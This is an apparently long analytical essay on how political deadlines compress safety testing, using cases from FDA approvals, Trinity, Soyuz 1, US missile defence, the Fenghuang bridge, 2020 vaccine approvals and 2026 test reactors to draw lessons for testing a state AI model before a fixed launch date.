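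In a brief for the Cato Institute, the same researchers suggest that regulators could spread approvals more evenly over the year, or put some of the drugs approved in busy periods into a "holding tank" and review them again before giving final permission. The second idea would also work for a single AI model. A government could announce at the summit that a model had provisionally passed, then have a fresh team check the test results before anyone outside the project used it.

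### When a political date makes officials careful

Nie, Jiang and Wang (2013), in *The Impact of Political Cycle* (Journal of Comparative Economics), found fewer coal-mine accidents around the "two sessions", the annual meetings of China's legislatures and political advisory bodies. Provinces hold their meetings early in the year, and the national meetings follow in March. A mining disaster at such a time is especially embarrassing for local officials, whose careers depend on their superiors.

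Different incentives can explain why this seems to be the reverse of what happened at the FDA. FDA officials got in trouble for late decisions, while the harm from a bad drug took years to appear (in Downing and colleagues' data, half of the first safety events came more than 4.2 years after approval). For a Chinese official, the trouble came if miners died that week, and nobody was waiting for the official to launch anything. In the stopping model, the political date therefore raised the official's share of the harm without adding a bonus for haste.

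It is less clear that the mines became safer. Officials could have sent more inspectors or told mines to stop work until the delegates went home. Accidents per tonne of coal would help distinguish between these explanations. Suppose a province normally mines 50 million tonnes a month and 100 miners die, which is two deaths per million tonnes. If it mines 30 million tonnes in the meeting month and 60 miners die, the rate is still two, and the remaining work is as dangerous as before. Researchers also have to account for the Lunar New Year, when many miners go home, because it falls in the same part of the year as the provincial meetings. They can separate the two effects because the holiday's date changes from year to year. A halt does save lives in that month, but if mines then hurry to make up the lost coal, some of the accidents may only move to the next month.

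Another serious possibility is that officials hid accidents, because Chinese accident figures show signs of manipulation in another setting. From 2004, the central government gave provinces "death ceilings", and exceeding one could harm an official's chances of promotion. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, found that reported deaths dropped sharply just above the ceilings, which suggests that officials adjusted the numbers. One check is to look at the largest disasters separately, because a mine owner might conceal two deaths by paying the families but would find it much harder to conceal 50. If only small accidents become rarer during the meetings, concealment is the more likely explanation.

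All three possibilities have counterparts in AI. A government that fears an embarrassing failure at a summit might test a model more thoroughly, postpone risky uses until afterward, or withhold bad results. Even more thorough testing would probably focus on failures that an audience could see during the event. For example, testers might spend a week checking that the model doesn't insult a visiting president and no time checking whether it helps people build biological weapons.

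### How much carries over to AI

By late 2026, nobody appeared to have published a study of whether AI developers test less before a release with a fixed date, or whether such releases go worse. The methods above would be hard to use for such a study because they need many similar decisions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious problems from 5% to 15% of releases, a researcher would need about 140 releases with fixed dates and 140 without. A government that launched four models a year would take 70 years to reach that total of 280.

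The worst harms from AI may not show up in counts. Suppose that each release has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that keeping to a political date raises it to 2%. The chance of no catastrophe after ten releases would be 82% if they were all rushed and 90% if none were. A government could take twice the risk for years without a catastrophe, and would probably cite that record as proof that its deadlines were harmless. Drug regulators at least receive some reports from doctors and manufacturers, though these are incomplete, but there may be no reports about an AI model in internal use.

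The size of the effect is even less likely than its direction to carry over to AI testing. FDA reviewers who hurried still had the results of finished trials, and the agency had handled hundreds of similar applications. Testers of a new AI model would still be gathering the evidence themselves when the deadline arrived, so they could have missing results as well as less time to interpret the rest. This suggests the damage could be greater than in the drug studies. On the other hand, a famous AI launch might receive much closer scrutiny than a drug that the FDA approves in the week before Christmas, because routine drug approvals, unlike the 2020 vaccine decisions, attract little attention.

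Researchers could make more progress by measuring testing instead of harm, as Carpenter and colleagues did when they checked which drugs had gone to an advisory committee. For each AI release, researchers would record which tests the developer had planned, which it had finished by launch, and how long outside reviewers had access to the final version. This would show whether fixed launch dates shorten testing, even with only a few dozen releases and no disasters. Developers would have to write down their test plans before setting the launch date. Otherwise, they could drop a test from the plan and report that they had finished everything.

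## Historical projects hurried to meet a political date

A state AGI effort would be a single large project rather than a stream of routine approvals, so its closest precedents are other large state projects with political deadlines. Four well-known examples are the first atomic test, the first crewed Soyuz flight, the missile defence that the United States fielded in 2004, and a bridge in southern China. The useful questions about each are who set the date, what was left untested, who objected, what happened, and whether politics was really the cause.

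### Trinity and the Potsdam Conference, July 1945

The Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, exploded its first bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. President Truman was in Germany for the Potsdam Conference and wanted to know whether he had the weapon before he negotiated with Stalin. The test, code-named Trinity, is the closest match to a state AGI effort with a deadline, since a government was building a dangerous new technology in secret and its leader wanted the result in time for a summit.

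Neither wartime president spent much time on the decision to test. *The President and the Atomic Bomb* (Anders, 1988) traces Roosevelt's approval to a progress report he saw in December 1944, which said a full-scale test would probably be desirable. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later described Truman's role as "one of noninterference". In practice, Groves alone was responsible for the schedule, the secrecy and the safety of people living nearby.

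Kenneth Bainbridge, the physicist who directed the test, recalls in *Preparations for the July 16 Test* that the planners first settled on 4 July, but by June were working towards the 13th. On 30 June, according to his *Final Preparations for Rehearsals and Test*, each division leader reported how soon his part could be ready, and the unfinished work pushed the earliest date to 16 July. CNM's *Testing the Bomb* reports that the project's meteorologist, Jack Hubbard, had forecast the best weather for 18 to 21 July and the second best for 12 to 14 July, so the 16th fell between his two good periods. *The Atomic Bomb Detonates* (2022) attributes the choice to the Potsdam summit, which explains why the test didn't wait two more days for better weather.

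According to the Nuclear Museum, Truman also delayed the Potsdam conference until mid-July in the hope that the project would have proved the atomic bomb by then. In the telegram *President Truman to Prime Minister Churchill* (1945), Truman described 15 July only as the earliest date practicable for him.

The schedule left little time to deal with a bad result. The bomb used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium, and on 14 July the scientists tested the explosives without the plutonium. The first data suggested that the bomb would fail. Hans Bethe, head of the theory group, reviewed the data over the next few hours and concluded that the bomb would probably work. Carr (2021) adds in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* that there weren't enough good explosive blocks for both the trial and the real bomb. George Kistiakowsky, who led the explosives work, spent most of a night drilling into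 faulty blocks and filling the air pockets with molten explosive.

The deadline affected precautions for nearby residents more. Two Los Alamos scientists had warned of a "definite danger" that radioactive dust would fall on nearby towns and force the army to evacuate them. According to a record of the radiation monitoring published by the Federation of American Scientists, pressure to fire as soon as possible led the monitoring staff to work feverishly on a plan that could adapt to whatever wind was blowing on the day. The army had soldiers and vehicles ready to move people out. Two days before the test, the project's doctors raised the radiation level at which they would evacuate a town to 15 roentgens an hour. (A US Energy Department worker today is allowed about five in a year.) The doctors may have had sound medical reasons, but changing a safety limit so close to a deadline deserves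 suspicion.

It rained on the night of the test. Rain could concentrate the fallout on a small area, but Groves had ordered the test for the 16th and refused to change the date. The leaders compromised by waiting from 4:00 until about 5:30 in the morning, when more people would be awake to see the flash. Hubbard's last forecast called the weather "possible but not ideal". Carr judges that they gave up some secrecy for the sake of safety and international politics.

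The bomb worked, and nobody ordered an evacuation. But offsite fallout was heavy, and several ranch families whom the army's survey had missed were significantly exposed, according to OSTI's *Safety and the Trinity Test*, an Energy Department history. Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, told Groves afterwards that the site was too small for another such test and that the next test should have no residents within 150 miles. The National Security Archive (2024) cites later National Cancer Institute estimates that fallout accounts for 9.7% of thyroid cancers and 0.3% of all cancers among people who lived in New Mexico in 1945.

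There is good evidence that politics fixed the day, but the harm this did is much harder to judge. With another two days, the project would not have enlarged the site and probably would not have found the missing families. Better weather might have carried the dust somewhere less populated, or just somewhere else. There was also a military reason to hurry. People were dying in the Pacific war every day, and in a note held by the Truman Library, Truman recalls suggesting in June that the United States give Japan a chance to surrender after the test. To meet the date, the project mainly gave up good conditions for a test that was itself dangerous. An AI project could make the same mistake by testing a very capable model before securing the computers that run it.

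### Soyuz 1, April 1967

The Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov took off on the first crewed Soyuz flight on 23 April 1967 and died the next day, when his parachutes failed. He was the first person to die on a space mission. Stories soon spread that he had cursed the engineers as he fell and that the Soviet premier had wept while speaking to him. The historian Asif Siddiqi rejects both stories in The Space Review's *Fifty years later*, which draws on diaries, memoirs and recordings of the mission's radio traffic. In the recordings, Komarov is calm and speaks only to the people he was supposed to.

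Before the launch, the design bureau had attempted three uncrewed flights, and all three went wrong. In November 1966 the first ship could not orient itself for re-entry and never landed. In December an explosion wrecked the launch pad. In February 1967 the third ship came down with a hole in its heat shield, and a recovery team retrieved it from the bottom of a lake. The obvious next step was another uncrewed flight, but the bureau planned to launch Komarov, send up three more cosmonauts a day later, join the two ships and have two of the crew climb from one to the other.

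Most of the designers voted for this. The majority overruled at least three objectors at various meetings, among them Ivan Prudnikov, a department chief who thought the new heat shield needed more testing. On 25 March Nikolai Kamanin, the general in charge of cosmonaut training, told a government commission that he and his colleagues had "full confidence" in the flight. On 14 April technical heads reported at least 101 anomalies in the two ships. Kamanin wrote in his diary the following day that he was not fully confident, but that there were "no sufficiently weighty grounds to object". The commission had heard only the first opinion. (His earlier interview with Warsaw Radio reads worse still. He blamed the recent deaths of three American astronauts on haste, and said that the Soviets were not tied to any particular date.)

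May Day was eight days after the launch, and the 50th anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution fell that November. Smithsonian Magazine also points to a summit of Soviet-bloc leaders held around the same time at Karlovy Vary, in Czechoslovakia. Siddiqi finds clear political pressure to fly, but only "reason to believe" that the planners aimed for May Day. Vasilii Mishin, who headed the design bureau, complained in 1990 of ignorant officials shouting "Let's go, let's go!", but denied in the same interview that the pressure had led his deputies into errors. He had a reputation to protect, so neither statement is strong evidence.

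RussianSpaceWeb's *Soyuz-1 flight planning* complicates the popular story further. In one account, Dmitry Ustinov, the party leader who oversaw the space programme, threatened to strip Komarov of his decorations unless he flew, but this is difficult to corroborate. Mishin's notes record that in January, before the third test, Komarov was pressing for crewed flights as soon as possible. The Soviet Union had not launched anyone for two years, during which the Americans had flown ten crewed Gemini missions, so ambitious engineers and pilots had reason to hurry even without a holiday deadline.

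There is better evidence that the missing test mattered. The official investigators concluded that air pressure inside the cabin had squeezed the parachute container during descent and jammed the main parachute. The reserve parachute then tangled with a small one that was still attached. None of the three uncrewed flights could have revealed this, because two never reached the right stage of descent and a hole in the third ship's heat shield let the pressure equalise. A fourth uncrewed flight might also have missed the fault, as four drop tests had, but it would have had a good chance of revealing it if the ship had stayed intact during re-entry. An unofficial explanation, that the factory had left the inside of the container rough and sticky, also suggests that the test mattered, because both ships would have had that fault.

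Even the objectors had never considered that the parachutes might fail. Unlike a vote among experts, a complete trial can find flaws that nobody has thought to look for. The other three cosmonauts survived only because controllers cancelled their launch after a solar panel on Komarov's ship failed to open and other faults appeared in orbit. The Space Review concludes that both ships would almost certainly have killed their crews.

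### American missile defence, 2002–2004

In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to start fielding interceptors in 2004. Interceptors are rockets meant to hit long-range missiles in flight. According to *Current Status of Missile Defense Program* (2004), by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a group critical of the plan, the original target for the first ten interceptors was October 2004, just before the presidential election.

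US law requires operational testing of major weapons, meaning tests under realistic conditions with the kind of crews who would use them in war. Early in 2003 the administration asked Congress to exempt the missile defence system from this requirement, but Congress did not agree. The plan still went ahead because the law forbids full-rate production before such testing but allows a few early units to be fielded.

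In March 2004, 49 retired generals and admirals publicly asked President Bush to postpone deployment of the missile defense system. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported the next month that intercept attempts had slipped by more than ten months and that half of those made in fiscal year 2003 had succeeded. GAO expected the system's effectiveness to be "largely unproven" when it went on alert that September. Thomas Christie, head of the Pentagon's independent test office, wrote that delays had put "tremendous pressure on the test schedule" just before fielding, as quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Technical Realities* (2004) predicted that the system would have no demonstrated ability to defend anyone.

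The government argued that a partly tested defence was better than none. The United States had nothing that could stop a long-range missile, North Korea might soon have one, and engineers could improve the interceptors after installing them in their silos. The Arms Control Association quotes Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, the head of the Missile Defense Agency, telling senators in April 2004 that the odds of destroying the expected threats were "very high". A rough calculation shows how he might have believed this despite the test record. If each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting and crews fire four at one missile, the chance that at least one hits is 94%.

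But the 94% figure holds only if the interceptors fail independently. In flight tests in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptor failed to launch. A software fault or a badly designed silo could stop all four at once, and then firing four would be no better than firing one. A military finds such shared faults through realistic testing.

The Pentagon didn't fully meet its date. It had put only six interceptors into Alaskan silos by November 2004, and in March 2005, four months after the election, GAO described the department as still "on the verge of activating" the system. This might mean that the election never mattered much, or that having interceptors in silos was enough for the campaign. Bush had supported missile defence since before he took office, and the concern about North Korea was real, so the timing alone is weak evidence of an electoral motive. The evidence that the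 fixed date compressed testing is much stronger, because the Pentagon's own test chief said so before the system was fielded.

The government's argument was also more reasonable for interceptors than it would be for most AI systems. An interceptor that misses leaves the country about as exposed as it was before, apart from the money spent and the danger that leaders take bigger risks because they trust the system. A flawed AI model can cause harm that would not have happened without it. The argument could still hold for an AI tool with limited access that repairs hospital software already under attack.

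### The Fenghuang bridge, August 2007

A nearly finished road bridge over the Tuo River at Fenghuang, in China's Hunan province, collapsed on 13 August 2007, killing 64 people and injuring 22. Many of the dead were construction workers removing the scaffolding, according to KHL's *64 killed in bridge collapse* (2008). Fox News' *Bridge Collapse Kills at Least 29 in China* reported that the bridge was due to open at the end of the month. Chinese press reports said that local officials wanted it ready for the 50th anniversary of the surrounding prefecture, Xiangxi, that September.

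Stone arches are risky to build in a hurry because the mortar takes weeks to gain strength, and until then the scaffolding carries much of the load. Extra money and workers don't make mortar harden much faster. After the collapse, a local official called the stone-and-concrete design "traditional and risky" and said the builders had chosen it over steel to suit the landscape, according to Christian Today's *Collapsed China Bridge Made of Rocks to 'Be in Harmony' with Nature*. It isn't clear whether anyone objected beforehand.

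The government's investigators blamed materials that did not meet the design requirements, work done in the wrong order and poor masonry in the main arch. They also criticised the bridge's owner for planning the work backwards from a completion date and hurrying the builders. Their findings treat haste as a contributing cause. Corruption also contributed. Courts jailed about 20 officials and contractors, including the head of the prefecture's road administration, who received 19 years. Shine reports that one defendant had to repay 259,000 yuan and 10,000 US dollars in illegal gains. Bad stone would have weakened the arch whatever the deadline, but a less hurried owner might have noticed it and made the builders replace it.

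Outsiders could do little to check the official version. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2007) reported that China's Central Propaganda Department banned independent coverage and that a group in plain clothes assaulted five reporters. Central investigators also had little to lose by blaming local officials. The political date was probably part of the cause, but the public record is not enough to establish how large a part.

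### How far to trust case histories

People remember these projects because they ended in disaster or changed history. A bridge that opened in time for an anniversary and is still standing gets little attention, as does a launch that a minister quietly postponed. Suppose a country runs 1,000 large projects and hurries 200 of them for political dates, and 5% of each group fail. A writer looking for hurried projects that failed would find ten, even though hurrying made no difference. To learn whether hurrying makes a difference, the writer would also need to count the 190 hurried projects that went well and compare the failure rate with that of the other 800.

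Almost any date is also close to some political occasion. Suppose a state has eight important holidays, congresses and anniversaries a year, and a historian treats any launch in the 30 days before one of them as politically timed. If those periods don't overlap, they cover 240 days, or about two thirds of the year. Even an eight-day window, the gap between Komarov's launch and May Day, would cover 64 days, so about one launch in six would look politically timed just by chance.

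Judging a decision by its result is a separate mistake, usually called outcome bias. If outsiders think a project's leader is equally likely to have accepted a 5% or a 30% risk of disaster, a success should lower their probability that the leader took the larger risk only from 50% to 42%, while a disaster should raise it to 86%. Trinity's success is therefore weak evidence that Groves decided well. Komarov's death is stronger evidence that his superiors decided badly, but the three failed test flights are better evidence still, because the people who voted to launch already knew about them.

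The hardest problem is that a political date often comes with other reasons to hurry. One can ask what the project would have done without the date. Without Potsdam, Groves's team would probably have waited a few days for better weather, but not much longer, because they wanted to end the war. Without May Day, Mishin's bureau would still have been behind the Americans and might have launched a crew in June without another test. These are guesses, and the best evidence for them is what people wrote before they knew the result. Christie's report and Kamanin's diary are therefore better evidence than the interview Mishin gave 23 years after the crash. Historians of a state AGI effort would need similar records from its testers, and a secret project might not keep them.

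## Vaccine approvals in 2020 and test reactors in 2026

Reporters covered two recent American conflicts between a political deadline and a safety review as they happened, so the record depends less on memoirs and later interviews. President Trump wanted a Covid-19 vaccine before the election of 3 November 2020, but the FDA kept to a standard that made this almost impossible. In 2025 he asked for three new test reactors to start up by 4 July 2026, the 250th anniversary of American independence. Four had started up by that morning, but the Energy Department had rewritten its safety rules in the meantime.

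### How the vaccine standard survived

In an emergency, the FDA can let people use an unapproved medicine if the evidence suggests it may work and its benefits outweigh its risks. The law doesn't say how long makers must follow their trial volunteers first, so the agency has a lot of discretion. It had used that discretion loosely earlier in 2020. The Washington Post's *White House clears Food and Drug Administration coronavirus vaccine standards* describes the vaccine standard as far more rigorous than the one behind two earlier clearances, for the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine and for plasma from recovered patients. Trump announced the plasma clearance on the eve of the Republican convention in August, and Stephen Hahn, the FDA commissioner, soon apologised for overstating the treatment's benefit.

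On 8 September nine vaccine developers, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, published a joint pledge to apply for approval only after their vaccines had proved safe and effective in a large trial designed to satisfy regulators such as the FDA. Each company had a commercial reason to file first, like the teams in the racing model, and waiting was easier once its rivals had promised to wait too. But the companies set no penalty for breaking the pledge and didn't specify how much evidence was enough.

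The FDA told companies to follow their volunteers for a median of two months after the last dose, so at least half of them had to reach two months. Most serious side effects of vaccines appear within weeks, and two months also gives some idea of whether protection lasts beyond the first immune response. The agency also wanted at least five severe cases of Covid among volunteers who had received the placebo, according to GBH's *FDA releases long awaited COVID-19 vaccine guidance* (2020). With fewer cases, a trial would provide little evidence of whether the vaccine prevents severe illness.

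The trials were unlikely to meet this standard before the election. Pfizer and Moderna began their large trials on 27 July. Pfizer gave the second dose three weeks after the first, so its earliest volunteers couldn't reach two months after that dose until mid-October. The typical volunteer, who had joined later, would reach that point in the second half of November. Latin Post's *FDA Releases New COVID-19 Vaccine Guidelines Opposed by White House* (2020) reported that Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, gave 25 November as his company's earliest filing date.

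White House officials argued that the standard could unreasonably delay vaccines, according to the Associated Press (2020). The two-month figure had reached the press in September, and on 5 October the New York Times reported that officials including Mark Meadows, the chief of staff, were blocking the guidance. Two unnamed officials told NPR that nobody had blocked it and that it had simply gone through review. The next day the FDA posted its criteria anyway, in the briefing papers for a meeting of its outside vaccine advisers. The White House approved the formal guidance within hours, surprising top FDA officials, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Sets Stringent Vaccine Approval Standards After White House Reverses Its Block*. AFP's *US agency wants 2 months safety data before approving COVID-19 vaccine* (2020) quotes a Twitter post from that night in which Trump complained that the rules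 made it harder to approve a vaccine before Election Day and called them "just another political hit job."

By then, the FDA had already been giving each company the same advice in private, as Peter Lurie, the president of a consumer group, noted in a statement, *FDA releases COVID-19 vaccine guidelines despite White House opposition*. Blocking the guidelines could do little more than keep the public from reading them, because the companies were already basing their plans on them.

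### Why nobody filed before the election

Once the FDA had published its criteria, lowering them became harder because the public would have seen it do so weeks before an election. The guidance was nonbinding, as Roll Call's *FDA releases high coronavirus vaccine standards despite White House resistance* (2020) pointed out, so the agency could still legally have accepted less.

The outside advisers also made a quiet decision harder, because they saw the data beforehand and met in public. On 10 December they voted 17 to 4, with one abstention, in favour of Pfizer's vaccine, and the FDA authorised it the next day. Newspapers reported that Meadows had told Hahn to authorise it by that evening or resign, but Hahn disputed this. Even if the reports were right, the threat seems to have sped up the decision by only hours.

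The manufacturers probably mattered most, because they held the trial data and the government had almost nothing to authorise without it. Pfizer had originally planned to check whether its vaccine worked once 32 volunteers had caught Covid, which might have produced a result in late October. The company dropped this early check after talks with the FDA. STAT, a medical news site, reported that Pfizer left samples untested in storage during the talks, and that there were 94 cases by the time it counted. Pfizer announced on 9 November, six days after the election, that its vaccine was more than 90% effective. Trump accused the company and the FDA of holding back the news.

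There is no good evidence that Pfizer delayed the count to hurt him. But a developer that controls the data could time a result to come after an election as easily as before it, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the timing was deliberate.

A state AI laboratory would lack the check that vaccine manufacturers provided, because it would own both the model and the test results, and no outside firm could refuse to proceed.

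### Whether waiting cost lives

Covid was killing thousands of Americans a day that winter. Pfizer had its first efficacy result on 9 November but filed on the 20th, after its volunteers had reached two months of follow-up. The follow-up rule therefore delayed the application by about 11 days, or longer if Pfizer would otherwise have made its early check in October. If an earlier start would have protected a million nursing-home residents 11 days sooner, one in 200 of them was dying of Covid each week, and the vaccine would have prevented 80% of those deaths, then avoiding the delay would have saved about 6,300 lives.

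Critics also attacked the FDA for taking three weeks over its own review. Britain authorised the same vaccine on 2 December, nine days before the United States. Under the same assumptions, the estimate for the full 32 days between Pfizer's announcement and the American authorisation is about 18,000 deaths.

Defenders of the standard respond that a vaccine protects only people who agree to take it. In a country with about 250 million adults, each percentage point of adults who refuse it because they distrust the approval is 2.5 million people. If one in 1,000 of them later died of Covid as a result, that would be 2,500 deaths. On these numbers, the 11-day wait saved lives overall if it raised uptake by at least 2.5 points. The 32 days would have had to raise it by about seven.

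Trust was low enough for such gains to be possible. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who said they would take a vaccine fell from 72% in May to 51% in September, when talk of a vaccine by Election Day was at its height. It recovered to 60% in late November, but by then people knew that the vaccines worked extremely well, so we can't tell from the surveys how much the FDA's standard helped. The case for the 11 days looks fairly good, though it is weaker for the whole 32.

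Two months of follow-up also couldn't reveal every side effect. One that occurs in one of every 100,000 vaccinated people has only an 18% chance of appearing among 20,000 vaccinated volunteers. Regulators discovered the rare blood clots linked to Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after millions of people had received it.

### Sputnik V

Russia registered its own vaccine on 11 August 2020, before the large trial had begun. The evidence came from two trials with 76 volunteers in all, who produced antibodies and had no serious side effects. The trials were far too small to show whether the vaccine prevented disease. President Putin announced the registration himself and said that one of his daughters had taken the vaccine. Its backers called it Sputnik V, after the satellite that the Soviet Union launched ahead of the Americans in 1957. The political aim was to be first, so the deadline depended on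 when other countries would approve their vaccines.

The vaccine turned out to work. In February 2021 its developers reported in *The Lancet* that 16 of 14,964 vaccinated volunteers had caught Covid, compared with 62 of 4,902 who received a placebo, an efficacy of 91.6%. Outside scientists complained that the published figures contained inconsistencies and that they could not see the full data, and neither the World Health Organization nor the EU's medicines regulator ever approved the vaccine. Even if the true efficacy was somewhat lower, Russia had released a useful product months early.

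That doesn't make the registration a sound decision. CureVac, a German company, also had encouraging antibody results from small trials, but in June 2021 its large trial found an efficacy of only about 48%. A government that registered vaccines on early results alone would sometimes have chosen one like CureVac's instead of one like Sputnik V, because it could not have told the two apart.

Russia also gained less from its early start than it might have. In early 2021 about six in ten Russians told the Levada Center, an independent pollster, that they didn't want the vaccine. The hasty registration explains only part of this, because many Russians distrusted official medicine long before the pandemic, but it gave them a reasonable argument for refusing.

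### Three reactors by the Fourth of July

Trump signed Executive Order 14301, *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 May 2025. It instructs the energy secretary to create a pilot programme outside the national laboratories and approve at least three reactors, with the goal of each reaching criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. Nuclear engineering did not require that date, and Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors*, which defends the programme, concedes that the government picked it for effect.

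The date was still ambitious. Kathryn Huff, who led the Energy Department's nuclear office until 2024, said that research reactors usually take at least two years to build once construction starts. The department chose 11 projects from ten companies in August 2025. It offered them a faster route through safety approval, but no money.

Private reactors normally need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent agency that began work in 1975. Its predecessor had both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC under President Obama, calls that "a very strong conflict of interest" in Michigan Public's *Trump's rush to build nuclear reactors across the U.S. raises safety worries* (2025). The order avoids NRC licensing by treating test reactors as research, which lets the Energy Department alone authorise a reactor if it controls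 the reactor and the reactor sells no electricity. The department, which also runs the Genesis Mission, was therefore both promoting the reactors and judging their safety. The NRC advised the department and lent it about a dozen staff.

The companies still had to satisfy reviewers. Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026) lists five stages: a partnership agreement, an agreement on the safety design, a preliminary safety analysis, a final one, and a readiness review before start-up. World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026) says this process mirrors many parts of NRC licensing.

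### What a zero-power test shows

Physicists describe a chain reaction with a number, k, the ratio of fissions in one generation to fissions in the generation before. If k is 0.99, 1,000 fissions shrink to about 366 after 100 generations. If k is 1.01, they grow to about 2,700. When k is exactly 1, the reaction is critical and continues at a steady rate, whether the reactor produces a fraction of a watt or enough electricity for a city.

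In a zero-power test, the operators hold k at 1 while the reactor gives off almost no measurable heat. The test shows that the fuel and control systems behave as the designers calculated. It is also fairly safe, because reactors mainly endanger people when radioactive waste products build up in the fuel and the fuel overheats, and a core at zero power produces very little waste or heat. For the same reason, the test reveals almost nothing about how the reactor would behave in a serious accident.

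Kincer and Houghtalen (2026), of the advocacy group ClearPath, and the Energy Department both count four reactors that met the date. The details below come mainly from two POWER articles, *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (2026) and, for Ward 250, *Valar Atomic’s Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* (2026).

| Reactor and company | First critical in 2026 | Site | Power level by 4 July |
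|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-0, Antares Nuclear | 4 June | Idaho National Laboratory | Zero power |
| Ward 250, Valar Atomics | 18 June | San Rafael Energy Lab, Utah | Zero power, then the start of a climb to higher power |
| Unity, Deployable Energy | 30 June | Idaho National Laboratory | Zero power |
| Aalo-X, Aalo Atomics | 4 July, at 12:20 a.m. | Idaho National Laboratory | Zero power |

Valar went furthest. It had said in May that its own target for 4 July was power operation, and its reactor, Ward 250, had cooling and control systems when it went critical. The blogger genathekernel (2026) writes in *The Race to Criticality* that Ward 250 powered an Nvidia chip on 1 July. That may well be true, but one such chip draws only about a kilowatt, and the reactor is initially rated at 100 kilowatts of heat. At the other extreme, Mark-0 had no equipment for removing heat or generating electricity,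 according to Nuclear News (2026). Kincer and Houghtalen, who admire the programme, point out that physicists first achieved zero-power criticality with "a pile of bricks" in 1942.

### Whether the milestone shrank

Critics can fairly describe zero-power criticality as a modest achievement, but the order called only for criticality from the beginning, so the government did not weaken a promise about power.

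The order describes a programme "outside the National Laboratories", and only Ward 250 clearly fitted that description on 4 July. The Energy Department called it the first to go critical outside a national laboratory. The other three reactors were at Idaho National Laboratory, and one of them, Unity, came through a follow-up scheme called the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad. A private company's reactor on laboratory land may legally count as outside the laboratory. On a strict reading, though, only one reactor qualified by the deadline, and a second qualified on 5 August, when Oklo started its Groves reactor on private land in Texas. Energy Secretary Chris Wright did not mention the location requirement when he announced success. In a statement from the Department of Energy (2026), he said that Trump had asked for three advanced reactors to be authorised and critical by the anniversary, and that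 "we have surpassed that ask and delivered four!"

This narrowed milestone was probably harmless. Idaho National Laboratory covers about 900 square miles of mostly empty desert and has tested reactors since 1949, so it was a better place for a hurried start-up than a site chosen to satisfy the order's wording.

### The rules the department rewrote

In January 2026, *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (Brumfiel, 2026) revealed that the Energy Department had replaced more than a dozen internal safety orders and shared the new versions with the companies in the programme but not with the public. NPR, where Brumfiel is an editor, counted over 750 pages cut, about two thirds of the original text.

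The largest cuts concerned security. Seven directives totaling more than 500 pages became a single 23-page order, which left out the detailed requirements for guards' firearms training and working hours. The new orders dropped a long-standing principle that operators must keep radiation doses as low as they reasonably can, even below the legal limit. They also removed the requirement that one named engineer take responsibility for each critical safety system, and replaced rules that mostly prohibited discharging radioactive material into public sewers with a statement that companies "should" avoid it.

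Some of these changes have credible defenders. Huff agreed that the principle on doses should be re-examined, because many people in the industry think regulators have applied it too strictly. Nick Touran, an independent nuclear consultant, argued that the worst possible accident at a small reactor is less severe than at a large one. Isaiah Taylor, Valar's founder, said that engineers learn to make reactors safer by building and running them. The department said it was expediting reviews while maintaining its safety and security standards.

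Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a persistent critic of the programme, said officials were "taking a wrecking ball" to the system that had prevented another accident like Three Mile Island. Huff and Christopher Hanson, who chaired the NRC until Trump fired him in 2025, both objected to the secrecy. The department published the orders about a month after Brumfiel's report. It said the copies companies had received earlier were part of an "iterative effort", but their cover pages were marked "Approved", according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026).

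The reactor programme differed most clearly from the vaccine case in its secrecy. Its reviewers had begun applying new criteria before outsiders knew they existed, whereas in 2020 the public could compare the FDA's decision with criteria published two months earlier.

### How far the date changed the review

Some officials openly tied the review to the anniversary. In June 2025 Seth Cohen, an Energy Department lawyer, promised company executives that safety officials would do whatever was needed so that "the government is not stopping you" from starting up by the anniversary. The order gave each approved applicant a team to speed up its application. The team included representatives of any part of the department with authority to "oppose, or approve the application", so people whose offices might have had to reject an application were assigned to help the applicant. Each member reported directly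 to the secretary, Wright, who had been on Oklo's board until he joined the government. In November 2025 the department asked universities for volunteers to help with safety reviews, which suggests that its roughly 30 reviewers had too much to do.

But the department might have cut many of the same rules without an anniversary. A separate part of the order, which doesn't depend on 4 July, required it to revise its procedures within 90 days so that test reactors could run within two years of a complete application. Several of the cuts also had little to do with meeting the date. A core at zero power gives workers very small doses of radiation, so dropping the principle on doses would save little time or money before July 2026. It would save much more at commercial plants, where companies could build with less concrete shielding. In his memo ending the principle, Wright cited the economic burden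 on nuclear energy as one reason.

It isn't clear that shorter rules made the reviews faster. Hanson thought companies might find it harder to comply after the department removed explicit instructions. Tison Campbell, a former NRC lawyer, worried that companies following the looser rules could break environmental laws that still applied.

Eight of the 11 original projects missed the deadline, and Valar received approval of its final safety analysis on 23 April, eight weeks before it started its reactor. This is some evidence that the stages of review were real checks. But the president had asked for only three reactors, so the department had much less reason to hurry the other projects.

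The deadline almost certainly made the companies build faster. Aalo says it went from breaking ground to a chain reaction in eight months, and it finished 20 minutes into the anniversary. The timing also looks like the pattern Carpenter and Grimmer predicted for regulators with a deadline. Four private reactors in the department's programmes went critical in the month up to 4 July, and only one more did in the next 20 weeks. But five reactors are too few to prove anything, and some of the later projects were attempting something harder. Radiant, for example, wants to run its Kaleidos reactor at full power, and received approval of its final safety analysis only in late October.

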